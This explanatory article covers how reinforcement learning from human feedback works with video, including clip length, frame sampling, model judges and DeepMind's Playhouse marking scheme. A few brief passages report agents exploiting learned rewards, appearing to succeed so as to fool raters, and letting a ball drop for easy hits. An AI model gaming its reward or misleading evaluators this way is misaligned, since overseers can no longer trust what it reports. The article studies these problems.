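# Why reinforcement learning from human feedback on video is hard: frame rate, clip length, context limits and written descriptions

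## How a judgement about a video becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI system on people's judgements about its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that receives observations and chooses actions) gets a numerical reward at each step, and training changes the program so that it gets more reward. Somebody has to write the rule that calculates the reward. This is easy for a game with a score but not for a task like cleaning a table, even though almost anyone can watch two attempts and point to the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback turns these comparisons into a reward.

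Most people know the method from chatbots, where the judge compares two written answers. For a robot or a game-playing agent, the judge usually compares videos. These are harder to compare because they take time to watch, the moment that matters may last a fraction of a second, and an AI model that replaces the human judge often receives only a small sample of the frames.

### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, described the loop that later work still follows:

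1. The agent acts, and software records its trajectory: everything the agent saw and did in one episode.
2. Software takes two clips from the recorded trajectories and shows them to a judge. A clip is a short continuous piece of a recording, one to two seconds long in the 2017 experiments on Atari games and simulated robots.
3. The judge picks the better clip, calls them equally good, or declares them impossible to compare. Software stores the answer as a preference judgement and discards the pair if the judge could not compare it.
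4. A second neural network, the reward model, assigns a number to each step of a recording. Training adjusts this network until its numbers agree with the stored judgements.
5. The agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's output as its reward.

These processes run side by side and repeat, because a retrained agent behaves in new ways that earlier judgements do not cover. When Christiano and colleagues collected judgements only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned bizarre behaviour that earned a high predicted reward.

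A reward model is used because an agent may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person can watch. In the 2017 work, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the reward model scored the rest. The agent therefore learns to maximise the model's prediction of the judge's opinion, including any errors in that prediction.

Since labels are scarce, it matters which pairs of clips the judge compares. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different random samples of the same judgements, then asked for judgements on the pairs the models disagreed about most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

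### The Bradley-Terry formula

The reward model produces a number for each step, while the judge produces a choice between two clips. To connect them, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for scoring items on the basis of paired comparisons. Write R(A) for the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of clip A, and R(B) for the same sum over clip B. The probability that the judge prefers A is then

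P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Dividing top and bottom by exp R(A) gives an equivalent form:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−D)), where D = R(A) − R(B)

The probability depends only on D, the difference between the two sums. It is 50% when D is 0, 73% when D is 1 and 95% when D is 3. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

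Training then looks for rewards that make the recorded answers probable. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for a single judgement is

loss = −m(A) · log P(A over B) − m(B) · log P(B over A)

Here m(A) is 1 and m(B) is 0 if the judge chose A, and the values are swapped if the judge chose B. For a tie, both are one half. The total loss is the sum over all stored judgements.

Suppose an agent is playing Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build with blocks. In clip A it finishes chopping a log from a tree at the third step, and in clip B it only wanders about. Real clips have dozens of frames, but four steps are enough here. The reward model currently gives these numbers:

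| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Clip B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The difference is 1.0, so the predicted probability that the judge prefers A is 0.73. If the judge chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the judge chooses B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and the correction will be larger.

If the judge chose A, the slope of the loss is −0.27 (0.73 − 1) with respect to each reward in A and +0.27 with respect to each reward in B. If training adjusted the eight rewards directly, moving each by half its slope in the direction that lowers the loss, every reward in A would rise by about 0.13 and every reward in B would fall by the same amount. The sums would become 2.04 and −0.04, and the predicted probability that the judge prefers A would rise from 0.73 to 0.89. In practice, training changes the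 network's weights, which changes the rewards indirectly, but the slope for each reward is the same.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues allowed for the mistakes people sometimes make even when the better clip is obvious. They assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, which changes the 0.73 in the example to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 0.71. The predicted probability can never exceed 95%, however large the difference between two clips, so one mistake on an easy pair cannot produce an enormous loss.

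### What a single label leaves open

The correction in the example applied equally to the step with the log and the three uneventful steps around it, because the formula contains only the two sums. The judge's answer would fit equally well if the reward model put the whole 1.5 on step 3, the whole 1.5 on step 1, or 0.375 on every step.

Comparisons between clips also don't determine the overall level of the reward. Adding 10 to the reward at every step of both clips changes the sums to 41.5 and 40.5 but leaves the difference between them the same. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the reward model's output to an average of zero before training the agent on it.

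Finding the steps that earned a preference is known as the credit assignment problem. Many labels together can solve part of it. Frames of aimless walking appear in winning and losing clips alike, so the increases and decreases in their predicted reward tend to cancel. Frames of a falling log appear mostly in winning clips, so their predicted reward tends to rise. But this takes many comparisons, and a reward model can rank the labelled pairs correctly without identifying the steps that mattered. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) notes that many reward functions give the preferred trajectory the higher total and still go wrong on behaviour outside the labelled set.

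*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines the rewards that a standard reward model learned for a simulated robot closing a box. Within each clip, the learned reward was almost flat, although the true reward varied a good deal. The paper's explanation is that the loss stops pushing once the preferred clip's total is ahead. The push actually shrinks without reaching zero, but little of it remains to make the model single out the decisive moment. In the example above, the push is 0.27 when the totals differ by 1, and it would be 0.007 if they differed by 5.

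Gao and colleagues then gave more weight to steps that resembled an expert demonstration. With 100 labels and one demonstration, the success rate on box closing rose from 1.6% to 46.8%. Some of that gain must come from the extra information in the demonstration. A drawer-opening task left little room for improvement because the standard method already reached 92%.

People may not judge clips by the sum of rewards at all. An agent that plays well from a hopeless position collects little reward, yet a viewer may prefer its clip to one of careless play from a good position. An alternative formula uses regret instead, which measures how far each decision fell short of the best one available. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that regret fits a set of real human preferences better, but that the summed version remains the most common because it is simpler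 to learn with.

### When a model replaces the person

Each comparison conveys very little information, so the loop needs many of them, and human judges are slow, expensive and prone to missing things. *ViSTa Dataset* (Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues, 2024) gives these reasons for replacing them, and adds that an agent can fool people who can't check every frame by only appearing to succeed. The usual replacement is a vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text and answers in text. A vision-language model used this way is a model judge.

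In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) kept the 2017 loop but replaced the human judge with a vision-language model. Their program drew two images from the agent's recent experience and sent them to the model with a one-sentence description of the goal. The model first wrote a comparison of the images, then a second prompt had it turn that comparison into a label: first image better, second image better, or no discernible difference. The program dropped pairs with no discernible difference. Each "clip" was a single image, so the sum in the Bradley-Terry formula had one term. Wang and colleagues asked for comparisons because raw scores from such models tend to be noisy, and across seven simulated tasks the comparisons trained better agents than scores did. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) still uses this approach, alternating between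 querying a model for labels on image pairs, fitting a preference model and improving the agent.

A model judge can also score a recording directly, without a separate reward model. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays 3D video games. For part of its training, Google's Gemini model rated each video of the agent's behaviour from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on those ratings. The team adjusted the scoring instructions until the ratings agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings. In a game that was new to the agent, its ratings on a fixed set of tasks rose until all were above 50, the threshold for success. The same kind of judge produced both these ratings and the training signal, so the ratings are weak evidence about the judge's own mistakes. Elsewhere in the project, five human raters assessed each video of the agent because raters did not always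 agree.

*RoboReward* (January 2026) tested 22 vision-language models as judges of real robot recordings. The most accurate was a small model trained for this task. The accuracy of the leading general-purpose models varied widely and unevenly across robots and scenes, and even small errors in the reward could hurt the trained agent. One compromise is to have a model that is cheap to run label most pairs and to send selected pairs to a more reliable judge, as *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) does.

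### How a model receives a video

A vision-language model takes in a video as a series of still frames. Software selects these either at a fixed rate, such as one per second, or as a fixed number spread evenly over the recording. A network called a vision encoder divides each frame into small square patches and computes numerical features for them. Another component converts those features into visual tokens, the units in which the language model takes in images, much as it takes in text as word fragments. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, this component merges each two-by-two block of features into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). A written timestamp, such as "3.0 seconds", precedes each group of frames to show the model when things happened.

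Some encoders also process consecutive frames together. *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames* (2026) gives a formula for the total number of tokens. If the encoder groups u frames at a time and each group yields b tokens, T frames produce (T/u) × b tokens. For example, 64 frames in groups of two, with 200 tokens per group, produce 6,400 tokens.

The visual tokens, the timestamps and the question to the judge must all fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. Qwen3-VL's context window is about 256,000 tokens. One frame takes up tens to hundreds of tokens, depending on the model and the resolution.

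A judge can therefore receive frames at a far lower rate than the camera or the game produced them. In its documentation, Google gives one frame per second as the default for Gemini and notes that fast action may lose detail. *VideoNet* (May 2026) tested action recognition at one frame per second for Gemini 3.1 Pro, one frame per second up to 256 frames for GPT-5.4, and two frames per second for Qwen3-VL. The actual rate can also be lower than the one requested. *NEST* (2026), which tests models on whole films, requested one frame per second for Qwen3-VL, but the model's preprocessing cut each film to 768 frames, or about one every eight seconds.

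### A ten-minute recording

In 2022 OpenAI trained an agent to play Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard, as a person would. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) reports that the agent played at 20 frames per second and that its reinforcement learning episodes lasted ten minutes, so each episode contained 10 × 60 × 20 = 12,000 frames. Chopping a single log takes three seconds, or 60 frames, and a proficient player needs a median of 50 seconds to gather wood and make a crafting table.

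OpenAI did not use preference judgements for this agent. It paid a set reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, which worked because software can count items. The company also had contractors spend ten minutes building a basic house, and for a task like that a count of items is a poor guide to which attempt is better. Somebody, or some model, would have to look at the recordings. Whoever sets up that comparison has three choices to make:

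- How many of the 12,000 frames to show the judge.
- Where to cut, if the judge is to receive clips and not the whole ten minutes.
- Whether to show two recordings together and ask which is better, or to have the judge score each one alone.

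## Two-second clips of Atari games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. In Hopper, for example, a one-legged robot has to move forward by hopping, and in Reacher a jointed arm has to keep its tip close to a target. Every task already had a score or reward rule, which the team hid from the agent and used only to measure how well it had learned. They trained the agent on human judgements alone.

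| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Clip length | 1.5 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Steps per clip | 15 to 60, depending on the task | 25 |
| Human judgements per task | 700 | 5,500 |

Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm gave most of the judgements. They read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched two clips and pressed an arrow key to pick one or to answer "tie" or "can't tell". Each answer took three to five seconds on average, so each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

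The 5,500 pairs for one game contain 275,000 steps, or about five hours of play at 15 steps per second. The agent played for 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours.

With 700 human judgements, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. To measure the effect of human error, the team repeated the training with software that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Depending on the robot task, a human judgement was between half as useful as one from the software and equally useful, except on Ant, a walking robot. There, people did better than the software, apparently because their instructions told them to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

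The Atari results were more mixed. In most games, human judgements worked about as well as the software's judgements or slightly worse. In Enduro, a racing game, they led to better play than ordinary reinforcement learning on the game's score, because raters rewarded any progress towards passing another car, while the score rises only when the player passes one. Each human result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

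The researchers also trained behaviours for which nobody had written a reward. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 judgements that the researchers made in less than an hour.

Judges can only reward what the video shows, and it doesn't show the forces at a robot's joints. The team therefore removed the penalty for large joint forces from the standard robot rewards. In the Atari games, they covered the score with a black rectangle, because otherwise the reward model could have learned to predict rewards from the score instead of the play.

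### Why the clips last less than two seconds

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were much more helpful per clip but much less helpful per frame. A longer clip contains more events, so a judgement about it carries more information. But the judgement is still a single answer, so credit assignment, or working out which events led to that answer, becomes harder.

Even in very short clips, raters took a while to understand the situation, so shortening those clips further saved little time. For longer clips, the time per answer grew roughly linearly with clip length. The team tried to choose the shortest clips in this linear range.

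The numbers in the next table are invented to show why that choice is sensible. "Value" is how much an answer improves the reward model, in arbitrary units, and the frame counts are for one clip of the pair.

| Clip length | Time per answer | Value per answer | Value per frame | Value per minute of the rater's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 3 seconds | 1 | 1.00 | 20 |
| 5 frames (0.3 seconds) | 3 seconds | 3 | 0.60 | 60 |
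| 25 frames (1.7 seconds) | 4 seconds | 8 | 0.32 | 120 |
| 100 frames (6.7 seconds) | 16 seconds | 20 | 0.20 | 75 |

Up to about 25 frames, people take nearly the same time to judge a clip whatever its length. Longer clips make each answer more valuable, so value per minute of judging rises too. Beyond that, judging time grows in proportion to clip length, and value per minute falls because longer clips provide less value per frame. The best clip length is therefore about 25 frames.

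This depends on how quickly the value of extra footage levels off. If an answer about the 100-frame clip were worth 40 units instead of 20, the rater would produce 150 units a minute and the longer clip would be the better choice. Christiano and colleagues describe the pattern but report no measurements of it, so we can't check how close their 1.5 and 1.7 seconds came to the best length.

They tested single frames only on the robots, because their Atari reward model needs four consecutive frames as input. Software made the 700 judgements in this test. The agents learned much less from single frames than from clips, and the researchers concluded that the agents would have needed far more comparisons to get the same results. The software's judgements had no errors, so the agents must have learned less because a single frame contains too little information. Clips have a further advantage with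 human raters, who compared short clips nearly as fast as single images.

Single frames would also produce too many ties in games where points are rare. If nothing happens in either of two frames, they earn the same score and the software labels them equal. Clips of 25 steps contain enough events that ties never made up a large majority of the Atari data.

Some earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons using less than ten times as much human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long.

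If raters spend most of their time watching and understanding a pair, another option is to ask them more questions about it. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) had people watch two robot recordings side by side and compare them on several criteria, including ones the raters had written themselves. On average, each label took less time than when raters gave only one label per pair.

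### Clips that are too short to understand

The clearest failure with human raters was Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colour while avoiding enemies. After 5,500 human judgements, the agent still could not finish the first level. The paper suggests that short clips of Qbert may be confusing and hard to evaluate.

The software's judgements partly support this. The software judged clips of the same length, and the agent trained on its judgements eventually came close to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning. So 1.7 seconds of Qbert contain enough information to train on, if the judge can extract it. But other problems with human labelling could have caused the failure, such as disagreement between contractors and labels arriving at an uneven rate.

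In a follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used the same 1.7-second clips and also gave the agent recordings of an expert playing. This time, human judgements on Qbert worked about as well as the software's. Compared with the real score over 25 steps, the reward model trained on human judgements missed small differences, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two. Over 1,000 steps, or a little more than a minute, the model's total matched the score well.

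Raters of short Qbert clips could apparently tell good play from bad, but not small differences in quality. Their feedback was enough for an agent that had already learned from an expert, but may not have been enough for the 2017 agent, which started untrained. The two projects also used different learning algorithms, which may also explain the difference in results.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor faced a similar problem with Hopper in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026). They asked eight people to rate clips of Reacher, Hopper or both. A Reacher episode lasts only 50 steps, so raters saw all of it, but a Hopper episode can last 1,000. The researchers decided that 50-step clips of Hopper were too short to judge the behaviour properly and set the limit at 200 steps. They did not go much higher because longer clips tend to make a reward harder to learn. They did not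 test this choice by measuring how well people rated clips of different lengths.

A step is a unit of the simulation, and its duration varies from task to task. The 1.5-second clips of 2017 contained 15 steps in some tasks and 60 in others. The fourfold difference in steps therefore does not show that people need clips four times as long as those of 2017. A rater needs to see a complete piece of behaviour, such as a hop and its landing, and the number of steps this takes depends on the robot and on how finely the simulator divides time.

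Clips of one to two seconds are still common in studies with human raters. Raters in *S-EPOA* (2024) judged 1.5-second clips of running and walking robots. Participants in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) watched two clips of about two seconds, one after the other. *STAIR* (2025) used clips of about one second to ask raters which was better, and clips of about two seconds to ask whether both showed the same stage of a task. The raters in *S-EPOA* and *STAIR* were the papers' own authors, who knew what to look for.

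### Clip length in simulations

Researchers can vary clip length much more systematically if software judges the clips. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) did this with clips of 1 to 20 steps from 30 small grid worlds, where an agent moves from square to square towards a destination.

The software compared clips either by the sum of the rewards within each clip, as the Bradley-Terry formula of 2017 assumes, or by regret, the shortfall from the best available decisions. In each case the reward model learned under the same assumption that had produced its labels.

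Longer clips helped a great deal when the software compared summed rewards without error. The rank correlation between clip length and the share of grid worlds in which the agent learned near-optimal behaviour was 0.80, where 1 would mean that every increase in length brought an improvement. The correlation fell to 0.51 when the software's choices included random variation. When it compared regret instead, length made little difference. The correlation was 0.25 without random variation, which was not statistically significant, and 0.47 with it, though the improvement was small.

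A likely reason is that regret takes the future into account. A single step away from the destination has high regret, even if the agent loses nothing during that step. A judge who only adds up rewards can tell that the step was bad only if the clip is long enough to include the resulting loss. Clip length therefore matters most if people judge only what happens within the clip.

Knox and colleagues used the same number of comparisons for longer clips as for shorter ones. Their result agrees with the 2017 finding that longer clips are more helpful per clip, but it doesn't show whether longer clips are worth the extra viewing time.

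Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, fixed the amount of footage instead. They assume a judge who considers both the rewards in the clip and a guess about what will happen afterwards. If the judge watches N steps in total, cut into clips of L steps, then with probability 1 − δ the error in estimating how good the agent's behaviour is will be at most

(1 / (1 − γ)) · √(L · ln(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) · ν

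Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay, and ν is the largest possible error in the judge's guess about the future. The square-root term grows with L because longer clips mean fewer clips, which makes the average less reliable. The other term shrinks with L because the guess is about a more distant future, which is discounted more heavily.

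To see how the two terms balance, take γ = 0.9, ν = 5 and δ = 0.1. These values are for illustration only. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the discounted total can be at most 10, and the limits on the error are:

| Steps per clip | Judge watches 1,000 steps | Judge watches 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.67 | 2.48 |
| 20 | 3.12 | 1.45 |
| 40 | 3.54 | 1.18 |

Of these three lengths, 20 steps is best for the smaller budget and 40 for the larger one. With more footage, each clip can be longer and the judge still sees plenty of them.

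Assmus and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using clips of 5 to 40 steps and six different viewing budgets. The best clip length grew with the budget. Software gave the judgements here too, so the test leaves out the seconds a person spends working out what is happening. A person would spend those seconds on each clip, so counting them would favour longer clips than the formula does.

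### Judging only what the clip shows

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues told raters to choose the clip in which "better things happen", and to consider only events they actually saw. Raters of Atari clips were to ignore how the agent got into its situation, so they could prefer a clip of an agent with one life left to a clip of an agent with three. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, raters were to treat the clip as average play, but if the clip might include even one frame of the agent dying, they were to treat it as definitely bad.

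The instruction excludes information about earlier causes and later consequences. A Minecraft agent that escapes from a cave gets full credit for the escape, even if it walked into the cave through carelessness. An agent that digs straight down looks efficient in a two-second clip if it falls into lava only after the clip ends.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with two clips of a car. In the first, the car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the second, the car is about to crash when the clip starts but ends up with only a scrape. A rater who counts visible events should prefer the first clip, because only the second shows any damage, but most people would probably choose the second.

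The instruction still makes sense, because reinforcement learning connects actions with delayed results. If raters penalise the crash whenever they see it, the reward model learns to give crashes a low reward, and the agent learns to avoid whatever leads to them. The raters only have to recognise a bad event, not predict it. The instruction also avoids counting the same event twice, once when it becomes likely and again when it happens.

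This division of work succeeds only if raters see the consequence in some other clip and recognise it as bad, and if the consequence follows soon enough for the agent to connect it with its cause. The 2017 Atari agents used a discount factor of 0.99 per step. At 15 steps per second, a reward 100 steps away, or just under seven seconds, counts for 37% of its full value, and one 20 seconds away counts for about 5%. That is adequate for Pong, but not for a ten-minute building task in which a mistake at the start spoils the house at the end.

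Raters don't always follow the instruction either. Ibarz and colleagues repeated it to their contractors and still found that, in Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The agent therefore sometimes benefited from letting the ball drop, because it could then get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game, the contractors penalized deaths that didn't lower the score in the real game, and the agent became passive.

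The short clips may have contributed to the problem in Pong and Breakout, because a 1.7-second clip can easily show a hit but may end before the point it leads to. Ibarz and colleagues did not test longer clips, so this is a guess. Some of the disagreement was ordinary error. The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs, while the formula's allowance for random answers covers an error rate of only 5%.

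Knox and colleagues measured how much people's judgements of a clip depend on things other than the events it shows. They recruited people online and taught them to drive a delivery van around a grid, with rewards expressed as dollars earned or lost. The participants then compared three-move clips. After excluding people who had not understood the task, the researchers had 1,812 judgements from 50 participants.

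They looked for the weights on three quantities that best predicted these judgements: the money earned during the clip, the most the van could still earn from its position at the end, and the most it could have earned from its position at the start. If people only added up the rewards, the weights would be 1, 0 and 0. The best-fitting weights were 1 for the money earned, 0.94 for the end position and −0.53 for the start position. So where the van ended up mattered almost as much as the money it earned on the way, and people made some allowance for a bad start.

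These participants could see the whole map and had practised driving on it, so they could easily judge how well the van was likely to do from there. Someone watching an unfamiliar game would find that harder. Even so, the result suggests that people asked to judge only the visible events have to suppress a tendency to judge what is likely to follow.

Comparing clips of equal length also doesn't show whether finishing sooner is better. The comparisons don't determine the overall level of the reward, and in a task that ends when the agent reaches its goal, that level determines whether the agent hurries there or stays away to collect more reward. When Knox and colleagues removed the pairs in which a clip ended early from their human data, the summed-reward method produced an agent that scored −12.7, where 1 is the best possible score and 0 is the score for random movement. The regret method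 scored 0.999 on the same data. Christiano and colleagues had avoided this problem by removing variable-length episodes from all their tasks.

### Comparisons or scores

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had raters compare two clips instead of scoring each one, mainly because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially in the robot tasks. They report this from experience and give no measurements.

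The team also tested whether a reward model learns better from comparisons or from exact scores. For the scores, software supplied each clip's true total reward in place of a preference. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because reward sizes varied so much that exact totals were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the team had reduced every reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better. Because the scores were perfectly accurate, human inconsistency does not explain the advantage of comparisons on the robot tasks.

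However, a comparison doesn't record how much better one clip is than the other. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 just as it loses to one worth 100. The reward model can only learn the difference from other pairs that include clips of intermediate value. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent never learned to bring its divers to the surface, partly because the preferences did not capture how much more that was worth than shooting another enemy.

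Kharyal and colleagues argue more broadly for scores. A comparison gives at most one bit of information and requires the rater to watch two clips, and if both are bad, the rater can only call them equal. With ratings, the rater watches one clip at a time and can mark it as bad. In tests on six simulated robot tasks, with software in place of raters, their rating method matched or beat three comparison-based methods while using the same number of labels and therefore half as many clips.

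Human raters did show the inconsistency that worried Christiano and colleagues. Kharyal and colleagues let participants choose their own scale and extend it when they saw something worse than anything before. Some used 4 levels and others 12, and people often gave different ratings to clips that had earned similar rewards. Even so, agents trained on human ratings did only slightly worse on Reacher than agents trained on simulated ratings. The participants who filled in a workload survey rated the effort at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

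But the researchers trained a separate reward model for each participant, so they never had to reconcile one person's 4 rating levels with another's 12. Projects that pool labels from many contractors, as the Atari experiments did, would have to reconcile such differences. The human study also had no group that gave comparisons, so it is unclear whether ratings would have produced better agents than comparisons from the same hour of human time.

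## Five-minute household episodes marked moment by moment

In the Atari experiments, raters compared two clips of the same game. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) wanted people to judge recordings that had much less in common with each other. They came from the Playhouse, a simulated house whose rooms change from one episode to the next. In each five-minute episode, one player, the setter, makes up tasks and questions, and another, the solver, tries to complete or answer them. A setter might ask for a tower of white objects and then for the colour of a nearby chest.

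Reward rules for requests like these are hard to write. If a setter asks for a ball to be put close to a box, the closest place is technically inside it, but the setter probably wants the ball next to the box, as DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) points out.

The team started with a solver agent that DeepMind (2021) had trained mainly to imitate human players. People then acted as setters for it. In some episodes, a second person watched, took over the controls when the agent was clearly failing, completed the task and handed control back.

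### Why raters did not compare whole episodes

Suppose that in one episode the agent fetches a toy duck but miscounts the chairs, and in another it answers every question but knocks over a tower. To say which episode is better, a rater has to decide how serious the miscount is compared with knocking over the tower. The team described this as comparing apples and oranges.

They considered asking people to have the same interaction twice from the same starting point. But in a long interaction, the agent's first few actions affect what the setter says next, so the two episodes soon involve different tasks. Even restoring the starting point can be tedious with a physical robot. Chatbots avoid the problem because software can give a model the same prompt twice and collect two answers.

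The Bradley-Terry formula does not require similar items. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), which deals with text answers, notes that the formula has traditionally been used for random pairings of players, among other things. It also calculates that variety can help, with a tenfold increase in the variance of quality raising the share of correct labels from 67% to 84% for the same annotators. However, this calculation assumes that annotators' mistakes depend only on the gap in quality. The Interactive Agents Team objected that people struggle to see the gap when two recordings have little in common. The team based this on experience and reported no measurement of how consistently people compared whole episodes.

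Comparing episodes is also slow, since a rater who watches two of them in full spends ten minutes on a single answer. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) raises this concern about comparing trajectories and suggests letting people choose the length of what they judge. DeepMind's solution was similar, in that raters chose which moments to judge.

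### How raters marked an episode

Each rater browsed one recording at a time, seeing the solver's view and the dialogue. Raters moved the mouse left or right to go backwards or forwards through the video, and clicked to place a positive or negative mark.

Raters were to place a positive mark when the solver completed an instruction or got closer to completing it, and a negative mark when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. If the instruction was to move an orange duck to a bedroom shelf, picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf were positive events. Picking up something else, wandering into another room and knocking over other objects were negative. In conversations, raters marked whether each of the solver's remarks was correct and relevant.

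Raters placed an average of 14 marks per episode, or one about every 21 seconds. The team collected 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 30,000 hours of recordings. The episodes included pairs of human players, who mostly behaved well, and the takeovers, which showed mistakes followed by corrections.

Most episodes had only one rater, so the data contain little evidence of how well raters agreed. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) gives some reason for concern. It examined moment-by-moment feedback from 50 people on three games and found that they gave very different values to nearly identical behaviour within the same recording. But they were responding in real time, whereas DeepMind's raters could rewatch the episodes.

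### From marks to a reward

The team treated a positive mark as a preference for a later moment over an earlier one in the same episode, and a negative mark as the opposite. They called the method inter-temporal Bradley-Terry modelling because it applies the usual formula to two points in time instead of two clips.

The reward model assigns each moment t a number U(t), called its utility, based on everything the solver has seen and heard up to then. The loss for an earlier moment t₁ and a later moment t₂ depends on the marks between them:

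| Marks between t₁ and t₂ | Loss |
|---|---|
| Only positive | −log σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁)) |
| Only negative | −log σ(U(t₁) − U(t₂)) |
| None | C · (U(t₂) − U(t₁))² |
| Both kinds | Training skips the pair |

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which the 2017 method used to turn a difference between clips into a probability. After a positive mark, the loss gets smaller as the later utility rises above the earlier one, and after a negative mark, it gets smaller as the later utility falls below the earlier one. If there are no marks, the loss is smallest when the two utilities are equal, and the constant C sets the weight of this case.

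This table follows the pseudocode in the paper's appendix. The formula in the main text is easy to misread because it has no minus sign and subtracts the preferred moment's utility from the other one. Maximising it, as is usual for a log-probability, would teach the reward model the reverse of the raters' preferences. Minimising it favours the preferred moment, but the gradient grows as the gap widens, so the utilities could grow without limit. With the loss in the pseudocode, the gradient shrinks once the model ranks the two moments correctly.

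The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

r(t) = U(t+1) − U(t)

The rewards over any stretch therefore add up to the utility at its end minus the utility at its start. An agent that stands still after finishing a task gets no further reward. It also gains nothing by repeatedly picking up and dropping the same duck, provided each drop lowers the utility by as much as the pick-up raised it.

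This also fixes the overall level of the reward, which comparisons between clips don't determine. Adding 10 to every step's reward would make the utility rise during stretches without marks, and the loss for unmarked pairs would penalise that rise. A reward of zero therefore means that nothing worth marking happened.

### An episode with three marks

Suppose the setter asks for the orange duck to go on the bedroom shelf, and the solver is already in the bedroom. It picks up the duck at 20 seconds (positive mark), knocks over a lamp at 35 seconds (negative) and puts the duck on the shelf at 60 seconds (positive). Take one moment before the first mark, one after the last and one in each gap, and suppose the reward model currently gives them these utilities:

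| Moment | 10 s | 25 s | 45 s | 70 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Three pairs of moments have a single mark between them:

| Pair | Mark between | Preferred moment | Its lead in utility | Predicted probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s and 25 s | Positive | 25 s | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 25 s and 45 s | Negative | 25 s | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 45 s and 70 s | Positive | 70 s | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

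Training skips the other three pairs because each has marks of both kinds between its two moments. The pair on either side of the lamp accident has the largest loss, because the model wrongly gives the later moment the higher utility. If training moved each utility by half its slope, the four values would become −0.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 1.7. The total reward between 25 and 45 seconds, when the lamp falls, would change from 0.2 to −0.7.

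Unmarked pairs help locate the change. Nothing happens between 25 and 30 seconds or between 40 and 45 seconds, so the loss pulls the utilities within each of those stretches together. The drop then has to come between 30 and 40 seconds. By marking moments, the rater has already done much of the credit assignment.

However, this episode has no usable pair that compares the finished job at 70 seconds with the start at 10 seconds, because the lamp accident happens between them. The model has to learn from other episodes that the finished job is better.

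### How well the trained agent performed

The team continued training the imitation agent with a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning. Software replaced live players by recreating the start of a recorded episode and replaying the human setter's behaviour while the agent acted freely. The replayed setter could not react to the agent, so the agent could not learn from asking a question and getting an answer.

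The team tested the agent on six simple scripted tasks, such as lifting an object or counting, where software could check success. They used these tasks only for testing. When the task was to put one object next to another, the imitation agent stopped improving after about 700,000 training updates, and adding the learned reward roughly doubled its success rate. The resulting agent outperformed the imitation agent on all six tasks, and also outperformed an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters.

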